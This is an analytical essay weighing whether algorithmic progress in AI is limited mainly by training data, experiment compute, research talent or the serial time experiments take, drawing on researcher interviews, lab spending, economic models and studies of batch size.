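The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of what is called algorithmic progress came from better training data rather than new algorithms. His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which he says has practically the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. Qwen3 does vastly better on benchmarks, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to data. Alibaba trained it on a much larger collection with a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and questions that resemble the tests, while Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages.

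He also points to labs' spending. Scale AI and Surge AI, which hire people to write and label training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from big AI labs. Much of that money goes to doctors, scientists and other experts who write questions and worked answers. Labs also buy simulated websites and other software in which models can practise tasks.

Millidge admits that his evidence is thin and rests largely on his experience in the field. He accepts that methods matter too, and thinks they contributed more from about 2025, when reinforcement learning began to work well and labs became more willing to change their architectures and optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters).

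Cunningham and colleagues contrast Millidge's view with the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which they read as finding that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. The central values of the study's fitted equation support this reading, since they imply that effective data doubled about every nine months, while effective parameters took more than a decade to double. If this reading is right, a shortage of new text need not stop progress.

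But this is weak evidence against Millidge. The statistical model could not reliably separate the two trends, and neither is significant on its own. Ho later wrote that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the split, so that most of the gain appeared to come from parameters. More fundamentally, a model that needs half as many tokens might have been trained with better methods or on better data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues say they can't tell which, so their result is compatible with Millidge being right. Ho now thinks better data probably accounts for most of the gains.

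As a direct test, Millidge suggested training models with old and new methods on old and new data, using the same amount of compute. Patel and Han (2026) have since done this on a small scale in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one publicly documented training method and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest budget, 10^19 FLOP, moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data improved results as much as a 12x increase in compute, compared with 3.7x for moving from the 2019 method to the 2025 method.

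This is the best evidence so far that data matters more, at least for small models in pre-training. It also gives a much lower overall rate. Changing the method and data together brought a gain of 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44x, so they seem to overlap quite a lot in compute terms. Yet Patel and Han found that the effects of method and data on benchmark scores mostly added up.

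Patel and Han give several reasons why the frontier could be different. Small models have little capacity and benefit a lot from careful filtering, while a large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text without much harm. Many improvements in methods keep very large runs stable or fit them into memory, which brings no benefit at 10^19 FLOP. The size of some gains also depends on training compute, as Gundlach and colleagues find in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Patel and Han did not test synthetic text or expert-written data, on which labs now spend heavily, so they may have missed some of the gains from data too.

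Even if Millidge is right, labs still need experiments. To learn whether a new filter improves the training text, a researcher has to train one model with it and one without. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told Patel and Han that many past improvements in data look like things automated researchers could find by trying changes and measuring the results. More chips would let a lab test more filters and mixtures. But small tests can mislead, since some of Yandex's gains from rewriting text faded in larger tests.

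Extra experiment compute helps less when progress comes from data that labs buy from experts. A lab can use chips to check whether a batch of medical questions improves a model, but people still have to write the questions, and how fast they do so depends on money and on how many qualified people the lab can hire. If instead most progress came from learning more from the same text, it would depend on new architectures and optimisers. Labs have to test these at several model sizes, as Moonshot did with Kimi Delta Attention, so extra experiment compute would help more. No published estimate separates the data that labs found through experiments from the data they paid people to write.

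## The view that experiments are limited by compute

People who think compute is what limits algorithmic progress argue that theory can predict little in machine learning. Nobody can work out on paper whether a new attention design or a new filter for training text will improve a very large model, so labs have to train models to find out. Because labs have more ideas than they can test, the number of chips they have determines how many experiments they can run each month.

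Suppose one idea in twenty works and a convincing test takes 100,000 chip-hours. A team with 2 million chip-hours a month can test twenty ideas a month and should find about one improvement. With twice the chips, it can test forty and should find about two, as long as the extra ideas are as good as the first twenty and somebody has time to run the tests. If the team hires more researchers instead, it will have more ideas but can still test only twenty a month.

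### Researchers at Google and Anthropic

In the March 2024 podcast episode *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Douglas how much more he could achieve with ten times as many chips for his experiments. Douglas, who was working on Google's Gemini models, guessed that the Gemini programme would be "maybe five times faster" and said that more compute would "just directly convert into progress". Patel called this an elasticity of 0.5, apparently by dividing five by ten. The corresponding compute exponent is higher, about 0.7 (log 5 ÷ log 10).

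This was an off-the-cuff guess about the whole programme. Ten times the compute would also have let Google train bigger models, so some of the fivefold gain may come from model size rather than from finding better algorithms.

Douglas's reasons are more useful than his number. He said that many people had long lists of ideas, and that choosing between them was hard because the results of small tests can mislead. He compared AI research to biology, where scientists have to grow cells before they can learn anything from them. He also asked why Google, with about 180,000 to 200,000 employees, couldn't speed up Gemini by adding hundreds or thousands of engineers. He answered that the team was shorter on compute to get results, and on taste in deciding what to try, than on engineering.

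Even Douglas said that research is limited by taste as well as compute. He also said that large teams are hard to organise, which could explain why extra engineers wouldn't help much however many chips they had.

Patel then asked why Google didn't give experiments a bigger share of its chips if research was short of compute. Douglas replied that big training runs also provide information, because a team that tested ideas only in small models might settle on methods that stop working at full size.

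Trenton Bricken, the other guest, worked at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He agreed that machine learning is "so empirical" and compared the field's progress to evolution, in which small variations compete and the better ones survive. But he said his own team's big shortage was of talented engineers, which suggests that shortages can differ between teams at frontier labs.

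By May 2025, when Patel released *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Douglas had moved to Anthropic and was working on reinforcement learning. He cited Noam Shazeer, a Google researcher who co-invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Douglas said that only about 5 per cent of Shazeer's ideas work, and that Shazeer succeeds because he tries so many. This illustrates the compute argument, since a researcher with that success rate needs about twenty tests for each success.

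Other parts of the interview fit this view less well. Patel asked why labs had spent only about $1 million on reinforcement learning when they were spending hundreds of millions on the base models. Douglas compared the decision to choosing when to launch a spacecraft, because one that leaves later with better engines may arrive first. Labs wanted to be sure they had the right algorithm before they paid for a large run. At that point they were waiting for a method, although they also needed chips for the smaller experiments that would produce it.

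Remarks by Bricken and Douglas suggest that compute was not the only constraint. Bricken complained that there were "just not enough people" to pursue all the easy improvements. He had five projects he wanted people to work on and was mentoring one, even though his team had grown sixfold since he joined. Douglas described labs as desperate to find and train enough staff.

In another 2025 interview, Patel's *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, Shazeer put the odds even lower than Douglas had. He said an idea that a brilliant researcher feels certain about has a 2 per cent chance of working. A lab with those odds needs about fifty tests for each success. Shazeer and Dean, Google's chief scientist, were two of the three leaders of Gemini. Yet Shazeer also said "We have plenty of compute", because top labs now have perhaps a million times as much as it took to train the first Transformer. He thought the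 trouble was that everyone wants to run their experiment at the largest possible scale, which he called a human problem. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, took a similar position later that year.

Dean suggested testing 100,000 ideas at a thousandth of full scale and then scaling up the promising ones. If he meant a thousandth of the compute, the first round would use the same amount of compute as 100 full-size runs, so even a programme of small tests can occupy a large number of chips.

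Shazeer and Dean agreed that the largest experiments are different. Shazeer said automation would not speed these up, because a lab runs each one only once and then has its best people work out together what happened. Dean replied that more hardware would help. Their comments fit the earlier evidence that labs' shortage of chips is most severe for near-frontier experiments.

### Competing for chips inside a lab

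Accounts since late 2025 are mostly about who gets the chips. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, helps decide this for a lab of about 500 people. In *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*, a December 2025 Core Memory podcast, he discusses having to rank about 300 internal projects. Core Memory also describes employees begging him for more chips. Chen has said in an interview that he could use three times as much compute immediately and ten times as much within about two weeks.

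These requests came after the company's computing capacity had grown very fast for two years. One explanation is that extra chips are still very productive. Another is that people always ask for more of something their own team doesn't pay for.

At Google Brain, which Google merged with DeepMind in 2023, each researcher received credits to spend on chips, and the price rose and fell with demand. *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, a May 2026 Bloomberg story carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that some researchers pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. This is better evidence of scarcity than a request to a manager for more compute, because a researcher who spent credits on one experiment couldn't spend them on another.

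Several people in the story left, including Andrew Dai, a former researcher in Google's AI lab. In the summer of 2025 he photographed a board game and asked Gemini who was winning, but neither Gemini nor rival models could answer. Dai wanted to build a model that understood images better but concluded that he would never get enough compute for it at Google, so he founded a start-up, Elorian. He also recalled that a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about three months. Some people gave up their projects as a result.

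Dai said that researchers who wanted more chips often turned to short-term questions whose answers might go into the next Gemini. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, said that people at top labs worked on language models partly because they would have no chips otherwise. If they are right, a shortage of chips affects what kind of algorithms a lab finds as well as how many. It would favour small improvements to the current design over ideas that might take years to produce results.

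The most recent evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, interviewed about 15 staff for a report published in November 2026. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the report as finding no evidence that experiment compute would be a significant bottleneck over the following 12 months. METR had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

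An Anthropic employee reportedly said that coding no longer held them up and that they were now short only of ideas and compute. This is weak evidence, because the quotation appears in Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), which an AI model wrote about somebody else's post on the METR report. The claim is still compatible with METR's conclusion, since researchers can be waiting for chips today even if their company will be able to buy enough to keep improving next year.

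### Forethought's interviews

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. In March 2024, interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies of every employee joined their company. Each copy had the same skills as the original and thought 30 times as fast, which gave the company 900 times as much thinking. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate, and the copies ran on separate chips.

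The researchers expected a much smaller speedup than if thinking were the only limit on progress, in which case the speedup should have been enormous. The table gives their estimates for one of their own past projects and for AI progress as a whole.

| Researcher | Speed-up of a past project | Years of normal progress, and how long they would take | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x | 3 years in 2; 10 in 4–5; 30 in 10 | 1.5–3x |
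| 2 | 2–10x | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3x |
| 3 | 8–11x, perhaps much more | 60 years in 3 | 20x |
| 4 | 10x | 3 years in 0.3; 10 in 3–4 | 2.5–10x |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years in 1; 10 in 1–2 | 3–10x |

Forethought summarises the overall estimates as 2 to 20 times faster. Only Researcher 3 estimated more than 10x, and Researcher 1's estimate for the first three years was below 2x.

Most of the five said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said that their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so more thinking wouldn't produce an enormous speed-up. Another listed plenty of places to look for improvements, including architecture, data, optimisers and arithmetic precision, but said that testing each one would still require compute.

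The researchers disagreed mainly about how much better a lab could use the chips it has. One had a gut feeling that competent people already choose experiments nearly as well as anyone could, and that noise in the results limits how much better they could get. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, and that better planning might find more of them. Asked what would happen if the company divided people and chips better between projects, Researcher 3 guessed a speed-up of 10x to 100x, while Researcher 5 guessed 5 per cent. For replacing big experiments with small ones, Researcher 3 said 10x and Researcher 1 said 5 per cent.

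They also described work that needs little compute, such as fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular job. One researcher thought that talent limited fine-tuning more than compute did. But some methods only work at scale. Training on human preferences, for instance, helped GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a lab that tested it only on small models could have rejected it.

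This is probably the best testimony for the compute view, because the interviewers asked everyone about the same scenario and pressed them on ways around the bottleneck. But they interviewed only five people. Forethought found them through its own professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress.

The scenario is also a poor guide to what limits labs now, because almost any company that suddenly had 900 times as much thinking would run short of something else, even if thinking had been its main shortage before. Some of the running time the researchers named may be serial time, which more chips wouldn't shorten.

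### What spending reveals

A lab has to pay for its chips, so its spending may be better evidence of whether compute limits its experiments than its researchers' opinions are. If a company spends most of its research budget on compute when it could have hired more people, its managers presumably think another chip is worth having.

Economists can turn this into an estimate by assuming that the lab buys its research as cheaply as possible. They might start with a simple model:

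research effort = chips^a × staff^(1 − a)

Suppose that the compute exponent, a, is 0.5 and the lab spends $700 million a year on chips for experiments and $300 million on researchers. Spending another $7 million on chips would add 1 per cent to its stock and raise research effort by 0.5 per cent. The same $7 million would pay for 2.3 per cent more staff and raise research effort by about 1.2 per cent. The lab should therefore move money from chips to staff until each takes half the budget. If a lab has already divided its budget to get the most research effort and still spends 70 per cent on chips, its exponent must be 0.7.

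Even if all this holds, a lab that has divided its budget as well as it can would make the same progress with an extra million dollars whether it spent the money on chips or on staff. Spending a larger share on chips only means that one per cent more chips would help more than one per cent more staff, but would also cost more.

The argument fails if chips and people can't replace each other. Suppose each researcher can supervise experiments on exactly 1,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, those chips cost about $17.5 million a year. Even if the researcher earns $5 million, chips account for more than three quarters of the budget. But adding a chip would achieve nothing unless the lab also hired someone to use it.

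Labs also buy chips to keep up with rivals, to impress investors, and because they can use research chips to serve customers later. A lab might want to hire ten more people as good as Shazeer at the going salary but be unable to find them, so its salary bill would understate how much it needs them. All these factors make compute look more important to research than it is, as do the published totals, which include final training runs and idle chips.

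The post that Barlark describes applies the argument to Anthropic. METR estimated that AI use had caused about 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in the company's progress, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but the post points out that growth in research compute could still be one. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, each has more ideas to test, and a sensible lab would give them more chips. Using Ryan Greenblatt's model, with an exponent of 0.45 for compute, the post reassigns 36 of METR's 80 percentage points to research compute.

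That is a calculation of what Anthropic should have done, and it uses no figure for how many chips its researchers actually received. It also assumes that extra chips cost the same as earlier ones, which the post acknowledges is probably false, since the company has to outbid other buyers or take chips away from its customers.

### Useful chips and binding chips

Many of these accounts show only that researchers would find more chips useful. To show that compute is the binding input, they would also have to show that more chips would help more than better ideas, more colleagues or faster results. People rarely make that comparison in interviews. The survey of OpenAI staff described earlier came closer, because it had separate questions about compute and headcount. The answers suggest that staff valued chips somewhat more than colleagues, though this may be because they expected coding agents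 to do their colleagues' work.

People are also bad at judging how changes in their own work affect the whole company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Yet METR found that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. If the staff were right, something other than their productivity was limiting progress, and a shortage of chips is an obvious candidate. But the staff may have been wrong, and Infobae reports that METR treated their answers as very weak evidence because they had put little effort into them. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and warned that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these.

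When a lab's supply of chips is fixed, giving more to one researcher leaves fewer for others. Dai might have built a better image model with more of Google's chips. His story shows that his project was short of compute, but not that Google's algorithms as a whole would have improved faster if he had got what he wanted. To learn that, we would need to know what Google would have done with more chips in total.

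Some of these researchers left because of how Google allocated its chips, which can be a problem however many a company has. Anna Goldie, another former DeepMind researcher, said that Google offered her more compute to stay. She left anyway to co-found Ricursive Intelligence, which has raised $335 million. She says that she has about as much compute there as Google had offered her, and that she no longer has to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission". Google could evidently find that much compute for one team once it decided the team was important enough.

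Ioannis Antonoglou's case is harder to classify. While working on Gemini, he felt Google was giving too little compute to post-training. He and his co-founder thought reinforcement learning would be the next big advance, and in 2024 they left to start ReflectionAI. Reinforcement learning did bring large gains soon afterwards. Google might have backed his idea if it had had enough chips to do so without cutting other work, but it could also have backed him with the chips it already had if it had judged better which ideas mattered.

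## The view that ideas and talent set the pace

Antonoglou complained about Google's judgement as much as its chips. People who hold the second view think labs lack good judgement. They accept that researchers need chips to test ideas, but they think good ideas, and people who can recognise them, are now scarcer than chips.

### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever helped create AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning, and later GPT-3. He was OpenAI's chief scientist before co-founding the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that AI had been through two periods and was entering a third.

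From about 2012 to 2020, researchers tried many different things to see what gave interesting results. Then GPT-3 and the scaling laws (formulas that predict how a model improves with more parameters, text and compute) provided a recipe that companies followed from 2020 to 2025. Sutskever thinks companies liked it because the risk was low. A company knew that buying more compute and data would give it a better model, while telling its researchers to discover something might produce nothing.

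Sutskever thinks this period is ending. Text for pre-training is finite, and models are already so large that he doubts another hundredfold increase would transform everything. Labs have moved on to scaling reinforcement learning, which uses a lot of compute for relatively little learning. He asks whether that is the most productive use of the chips, and expects researchers to go back to trying many different things, "just with big computers".

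In his account, the main constraint changes over time. In the 1990s, compute was the bottleneck because some researchers had good ideas but could afford only tiny demonstrations, which convinced nobody. Since then, compute has grown enormously, while companies have copied one another's approach until there are "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". As evidence that an important idea can need little compute, he points out that AlexNet was built on two GPUs, the chips used for most AI work. No experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs, which he estimates are equivalent to about two of today's.

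These examples include only projects that succeeded. At Shazeer's odds of one in fifty, a field would need about fifty such projects for each success. Even running all fifty at once, on two modern chips each, would take only a hundred chips, a negligible number for a lab with a million. So Sutskever seems right that researchers can find such ideas with little compute.

Learning how good an idea is takes much more compute. Patel objected that the Transformer became famous only after people had confirmed its value with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. He also said that more compute helps a company build the best possible system and is a big advantage when everyone uses the same approach. The headline of CTech's *Ilya Sutskever* described AI's bottleneck as "ideas, not compute", a stronger claim than he made. A few days after the interview, he wrote on X that scaling would keep bringing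 improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025).

His opinion may also have changed with his job. Patel's earlier interview with him, when he was at OpenAI, included a chapter titled "New ideas are overrated". He now runs a company with less compute than its rivals, which gives him a reason to think compute matters less.

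### Whether SSI has enough compute

Patel asked how SSI could tell which of 50 ideas was the next Transformer without the compute of a frontier lab. Sutskever answered that the gap in research compute is smaller than it looks. SSI had raised $3 billion. Its rivals had raised far more, but they spent much of it on inference, engineers and sales staff, and their researchers had to work on product features. He added that a company trying something different doesn't need the largest scale to prove that its approach works.

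Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever said that OpenAI has to divide its compute among many more lines of work.

OpenAI's figures give this some support. The company spent about $8–9 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and had about 300 internal projects to rank. An even split would give each project less than $30 million, including the cost of final training runs. If SSI spent, say, $500 million a year on ten projects, each would get $50 million. But OpenAI could split its compute unevenly and put $1 billion into one promising project, while SSI could do that only two or three times before its money ran out. So SSI may have enough compute to find a new method but not enough to test it in near-frontier experiments.

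### Knoop and the ARC puzzles

Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, took a similar position in a June 2025 interview. According to TBPN Digest's *Mike Knoop* (2025), an unsigned summary of the interview, he said that progress towards human-level AI is short of ideas rather than compute. TBPN's own show notes mention only that he called for new approaches. But ARC Prize (2025), which Knoop founded with the AI researcher François Chollet, had made almost the same claim in March, writing that AI was in "an idea-constrained environment".

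Evidence for this view came from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that are fairly easy for people. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, but ordinary language models scored 0% and reasoning models scored below 10%. If very large models fail at puzzles like these, making them larger may not help much.

Scores then rose quickly. By December, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6 per cent, and a system that the start-up Poetiq built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54 per cent, at about $30 a puzzle. In a review of the year for ARC Prize (2025), Knoop narrowed his claim. He now thought that accuracy was limited mainly by engineering, but that solving the puzzles cheaply was still limited by science and ideas. He also suspected that models were doing better partly because they had seen similar puzzles in training. One sign of this was that Gemini used the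 puzzles' colour code correctly without being told what it was.

Work on the puzzles also provided a good example of what an idea can achieve with little compute. ARC Prize gave its top paper award to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for a network with only 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its answer. It scored about 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, while DeepSeek's much larger R1 had scored 0.3 per cent in March. But R1 is a general language model, and a method that works on puzzles may not be useful for training one.

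Sutskever and Knoop mostly discuss what AI still can't do. Sutskever mainly objects that models generalise much worse than people, and he thinks fixing this will take a new principle. But researchers usually measure algorithmic progress on tasks AI can already do. A lab could be short of ideas for human-like learning and still have plenty of ideas for making its current methods three times as efficient.

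### How research taste works

Research taste matters for ordinary improvements too. In the last section's example, a team had 2 million chip-hours a month and each test took 100,000. The number of improvements it should expect is:

improvements = success rate × (chip-hours ÷ chip-hours per test)

Suppose one researcher's ideas succeed one time in twenty and another's one time in five. The table shows the number of improvements each should find in a month.

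| Success rate | 2 million chip-hours | 4 million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| One in twenty | 1 | 2 |
| One in five | 4 | 8 |

The second researcher gets four times as many results from the same chips. To match that, the first would need 8 million chip-hours a month instead of 2 million, and at $2 per chip-hour the extra 6 million would cost $12 million a month. In this sense taste can substitute for compute, because a lab can get the same results by paying for either.

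But taste also makes compute more valuable. The extra 2 million chip-hours give the first researcher one more improvement a month and the second researcher four more, so a lab that hires people with better taste has more reason to buy chips. More compute also makes taste more valuable, since the gap between the two researchers grows from three improvements a month to six.

So far the example assumes that the better researcher never runs out of good ideas, which people who hold the talent view would dispute. Suppose that researcher has only eight ideas a month with a one-in-five chance of success, and that everything else worth trying has a one-in-twenty chance. Twenty tests should then give 2.2 improvements (8 × 0.2 + 12 × 0.05). Doubling the chips allows twenty more tests of the weaker ideas and raises the total to 3.2. Hiring a second researcher with eight equally good ideas would instead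 raise it to 3.4 without any new chips, so talent limits this lab's progress more than compute does.

A second researcher would need different ideas from the first to add much. When Patel asked Sutskever what a lab would gain from copies of him, Sutskever expected diminishing returns, because a lab needs people who think differently.

Taste also helps researchers interpret failures. Sutskever tries to work out which features of the brain are fundamental (probably its huge number of neurons, but not its folds) and looks for ideas that are simple and beautiful. This gives him enough confidence in an idea to keep going when an experiment contradicts it, since the cause may be a bug in the code. If bugs spoiled half the tests of good ideas and a researcher believed every result, the four improvements a month would fall to two. The same confidence can keep someone working on a bad idea for months.

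Nobody has published success rates for individual researchers, so the real gap could be much smaller than fourfold, as one of Forethought's interviewees would expect.

### Five decades of data

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, tried to measure how much people and computers each contribute to AI research. (This is Michael Douglas, not Sholto Douglas of Anthropic.) They used the same kind of formula as the one for chips and staff in the last section:

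research output = A × compute^0.2 × labour^0.8

A is a constant that sets the overall level. With these weights, ten times as much compute multiplies output by only about 1.6, while ten times as many researchers multiply it by about 6.3. Sholto Douglas guessed that ten times the compute would bring a fivefold gain for Gemini.

Douglas and Verstyuk measured output in several ways. The longest series, counts of AI papers and patents, cover about five decades. They also built an index from results on 8,858 combinations of AI task and dataset, but it has only 14 data points. Compute doubled about every two years, while papers and patents doubled about every ten. The formula can explain this difference, because with a weight of 0.2 on compute, output doubles every ten years when compute doubles every two. The formula accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in papers, 93 per cent in patents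 and 73 per cent in the new index.

The 0.2 comes from payroll data and was not chosen to fit the history of AI. In 2017, American companies that provide scientific research services paid about 80 per cent of their value added (sales minus the goods and services they buy in) to employees. If markets are competitive and managers divide their budgets well, the weight on labour equals that share, which leaves 0.2 for capital. It is impressive that this number fits the history of AI at all, but many quantities grow steadily over fifty years, so other explanations could fit about as well.

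The same method would give a different answer for a frontier lab. The companies it was applied to do all kinds of research and spend most of their money on people. In the last section's example, a lab that spent 70 per cent of its research budget on chips had a compute exponent of 0.7. Value added is also a poor measure for labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips. It excludes bought-in services such as chip rental, so the calculation would leave out most of their compute.

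The compute and output data have problems too. Douglas and Verstyuk counted all the computers in the United States and assumed that AI research used a constant share of them. They doubt this assumption because Nvidia's revenue rose from 3 per cent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 per cent in 2022. Their benchmark measures doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than papers did over the full period, and they say faster growth in AI compute would help explain the difference. Papers are also a poor measure of progress at companies that keep their best methods secret.

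So the 0.2 is probably too low for today's frontier labs. The 0.8 also doesn't measure talent, because Douglas and Verstyuk counted every computer scientist and systems analyst equally. Their model therefore can't show whether progress depends on a few people with exceptional taste.

### What the market for researchers shows

Companies compete hard for those few people. In 2025, Meta offered to buy SSI, which was raising money at a valuation of $32 billion. Sutskever refused, but SSI's co-founder and chief executive, Daniel Gross, left for Meta. SSI had no product, and when asked how it would make money, Sutskever said the research would reveal it. The $3 billion SSI had raised was only about a tenth of its valuation, so investors were paying mostly for a small group of people and their unpublished ideas.

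This is strong evidence that companies and investors think exceptional researchers are valuable, but weaker evidence that talent limits progress more than compute does. Investors may have been thinking mainly of the potential payoff, since a 1 per cent chance of owning a company worth $3.2 trillion is worth $32 billion. Gross's new job also complicates the story. Meta had wanted him badly, and he says in Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman* that he is responsible for its compute strategy.

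We should also expect high pay for researchers if talent and compute make each other more valuable. At a lab that spends $50 million a year on compute, a researcher who makes experiments 10 per cent more productive by choosing them well saves about $5 million. At a lab that spends $500 million, the same researcher saves about $50 million. Pay could therefore rise tenfold because labs bought more chips, even if good researchers were no harder to find. Labs also use compute to attract and keep researchers. Zuckerberg promised it when hiring for Meta's new lab, and Google offered Goldie more of it to stay. These offers would make little sense if researchers already had all the compute they could use.

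Still, money relieves a shortage of chips faster than a shortage of talent. Manufacturers eventually make more chips when labs order more, but hiring a researcher away from another lab doesn't add to the industry's total, and training new ones takes years. If compute keeps growing at its recent pace, labs could run short of good ideas before they run short of chips.

A lab that is short of ideas can borrow them from other labs. Sutskever says that when one company makes an advance, others scramble and produce something similar after a while. Even if they can't see how it works, they learn that it is possible. Yandex didn't have to invent Kimi Delta Attention, but it needed chips to test whether the design worked in its own models, because ideas that do well in small tests often fail in large ones. For a follower like Yandex, compute may be the main constraint even if a shortage of ideas limits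 the field as a whole.

How quickly a lab can borrow an idea depends on how much other companies publish. Moonshot described its design in a paper, so Yandex could start testing it straight away. When Patel asked Sutskever how models could learn to generalise as well as people do, Sutskever said he had many opinions but couldn't discuss them. When labs keep more of their ideas secret, each depends more on the talent of its own staff.

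## The view that waiting time sets the pace

Even a lab with plenty of chips and excellent researchers has to wait for results. The third view is that this waiting, or serial time, limits algorithmic progress more than a shortage of chips or ideas does. Most of the researchers Forethought interviewed named the running time of experiments as their main constraint.

Researchers wait partly because they need the result of one experiment to design the next. Suppose a team has 15 candidate learning rates (how far each adjustment moves the parameters) and wants to find the highest one at which a model still trains reliably. Each test takes a week. If the team tests the middle rate first and halves the range each time, it needs four tests and four weeks. Testing all 15 at once takes one week but almost four times as much compute. Extra chips can therefore replace some waiting, but only when the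 team can list all the options in advance. Nobody could have planned Yandex's follow-up tests before seeing the loss jump in its preliminary run.

Training a leading model also takes about three months. Reinforcement learning on long tasks adds another wait, because the model has to finish a task before anyone can score the attempt. If a task takes eight hours and the developers want 100 rounds, each using the model trained in the round before, the run lasts at least 33 days. More chips let the model attempt more tasks in each round, but the round still takes eight hours. Developers can overlap the rounds, but then the model learns partly from attempts by an older version of itself.

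### Many experiments or fast ones

A lab can use extra chips to run more experiments at once or to finish one experiment sooner. Ilya Sutskever drew this distinction in an email to Greg Brockman and Elon Musk on 12 June 2017, when all three were at OpenAI. OpenAI (2024) published the email in December 2024 in a reply to one of Musk's filings in Musk v. Altman, his lawsuit over the company.

Sutskever wrote that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly" and that running many experiments is much less useful. He explained that until shortly before he wrote this, a large cluster of chips could not speed up a single experiment, so Google's only advantage over a university lab was that it could run more experiments, an advantage he considered small. By 2017, researchers could combine hundreds of GPUs and run an experiment 100 times bigger in about the same time.

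This was an argument for buying chips, and Sutskever asked for ten times as many GPUs within one or two months. In his view, compute is valuable because it saves time, so people who think waiting time sets the pace can agree that labs need more of it. They disagree with those who hold the compute view about what happens once extra chips stop making experiments faster.

In another email a month later, Sutskever wrote that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. He argued that people struggle to keep the details of longer experiments in their heads and improve on them, and that when an experiment takes less time, they just use a bigger model. If he was right, faster hardware mostly makes experiments bigger, and researchers wait about as long as before.

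Sutskever's 95 per cent figure was a guess he made while asking for hardware. He also wrote in his July email that OpenAI was "now bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas". In 2016 he had told Musk that large clusters mattered less than ideas from top people, which is closer to what he said in 2025.

### How far extra chips can shorten a run

The simplest way to speed up training is to raise the batch size, which is the amount of text a model processes before each update to its weights. Doubling the batch size halves the number of updates for the same text, and twice as many chips can share the work of each update. This works well only up to the critical batch size, beyond which the model learns less from the same amount of text.

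In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues measured this limit in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They took partly trained copies and continued training them with different batch sizes. The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 17 million tokens. They then trained the smaller model again, starting with a small batch and doubling it twice. This took 43 per cent fewer adjustments than the original run and gave a slightly lower loss.

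With 17 million tokens in each batch, a run on 10 trillion tokens needs about 600,000 adjustments in a row. At five seconds each, that takes about five weeks. Larger runs can use larger batches, since Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, found that the critical batch size grows mainly with the amount of text rather than the size of the model. If it grows with the square root of the amount of text, as some earlier work suggests, then:

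adjustments = tokens ÷ batch size, which grows in proportion to √tokens

A run on four times as much text would still need twice as many adjustments, one after another.

The lab could also try to make each adjustment faster by dividing the work among more chips, but the chips have to exchange data. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes several ways to do this. In one, each chip processes different text, and the chips pool their results before every adjustment. In another, each chip handles different layers of the model and passes its output to the next chip. As the lab adds chips, each has less arithmetic to do between exchanges, so communication takes up a larger share of the time.

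Each adjustment also takes a minimum amount of time, because the calculation has to go through the layers in order, forwards and then backwards. Epoch AI calls the resulting speed limit the latency wall. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024) estimates that with chips like the H100, communication starts to lower utilisation in runs above 10^28 FLOP, and the latency wall makes runs above 10^31 FLOP infeasible. Better connections between chips might allow runs up to 100 times larger. After that, developers would need bigger batches or models with fewer, wider layers. A lab that wants results sooner would reach these limits in smaller runs, because it has to fit the same chain of steps into less time.

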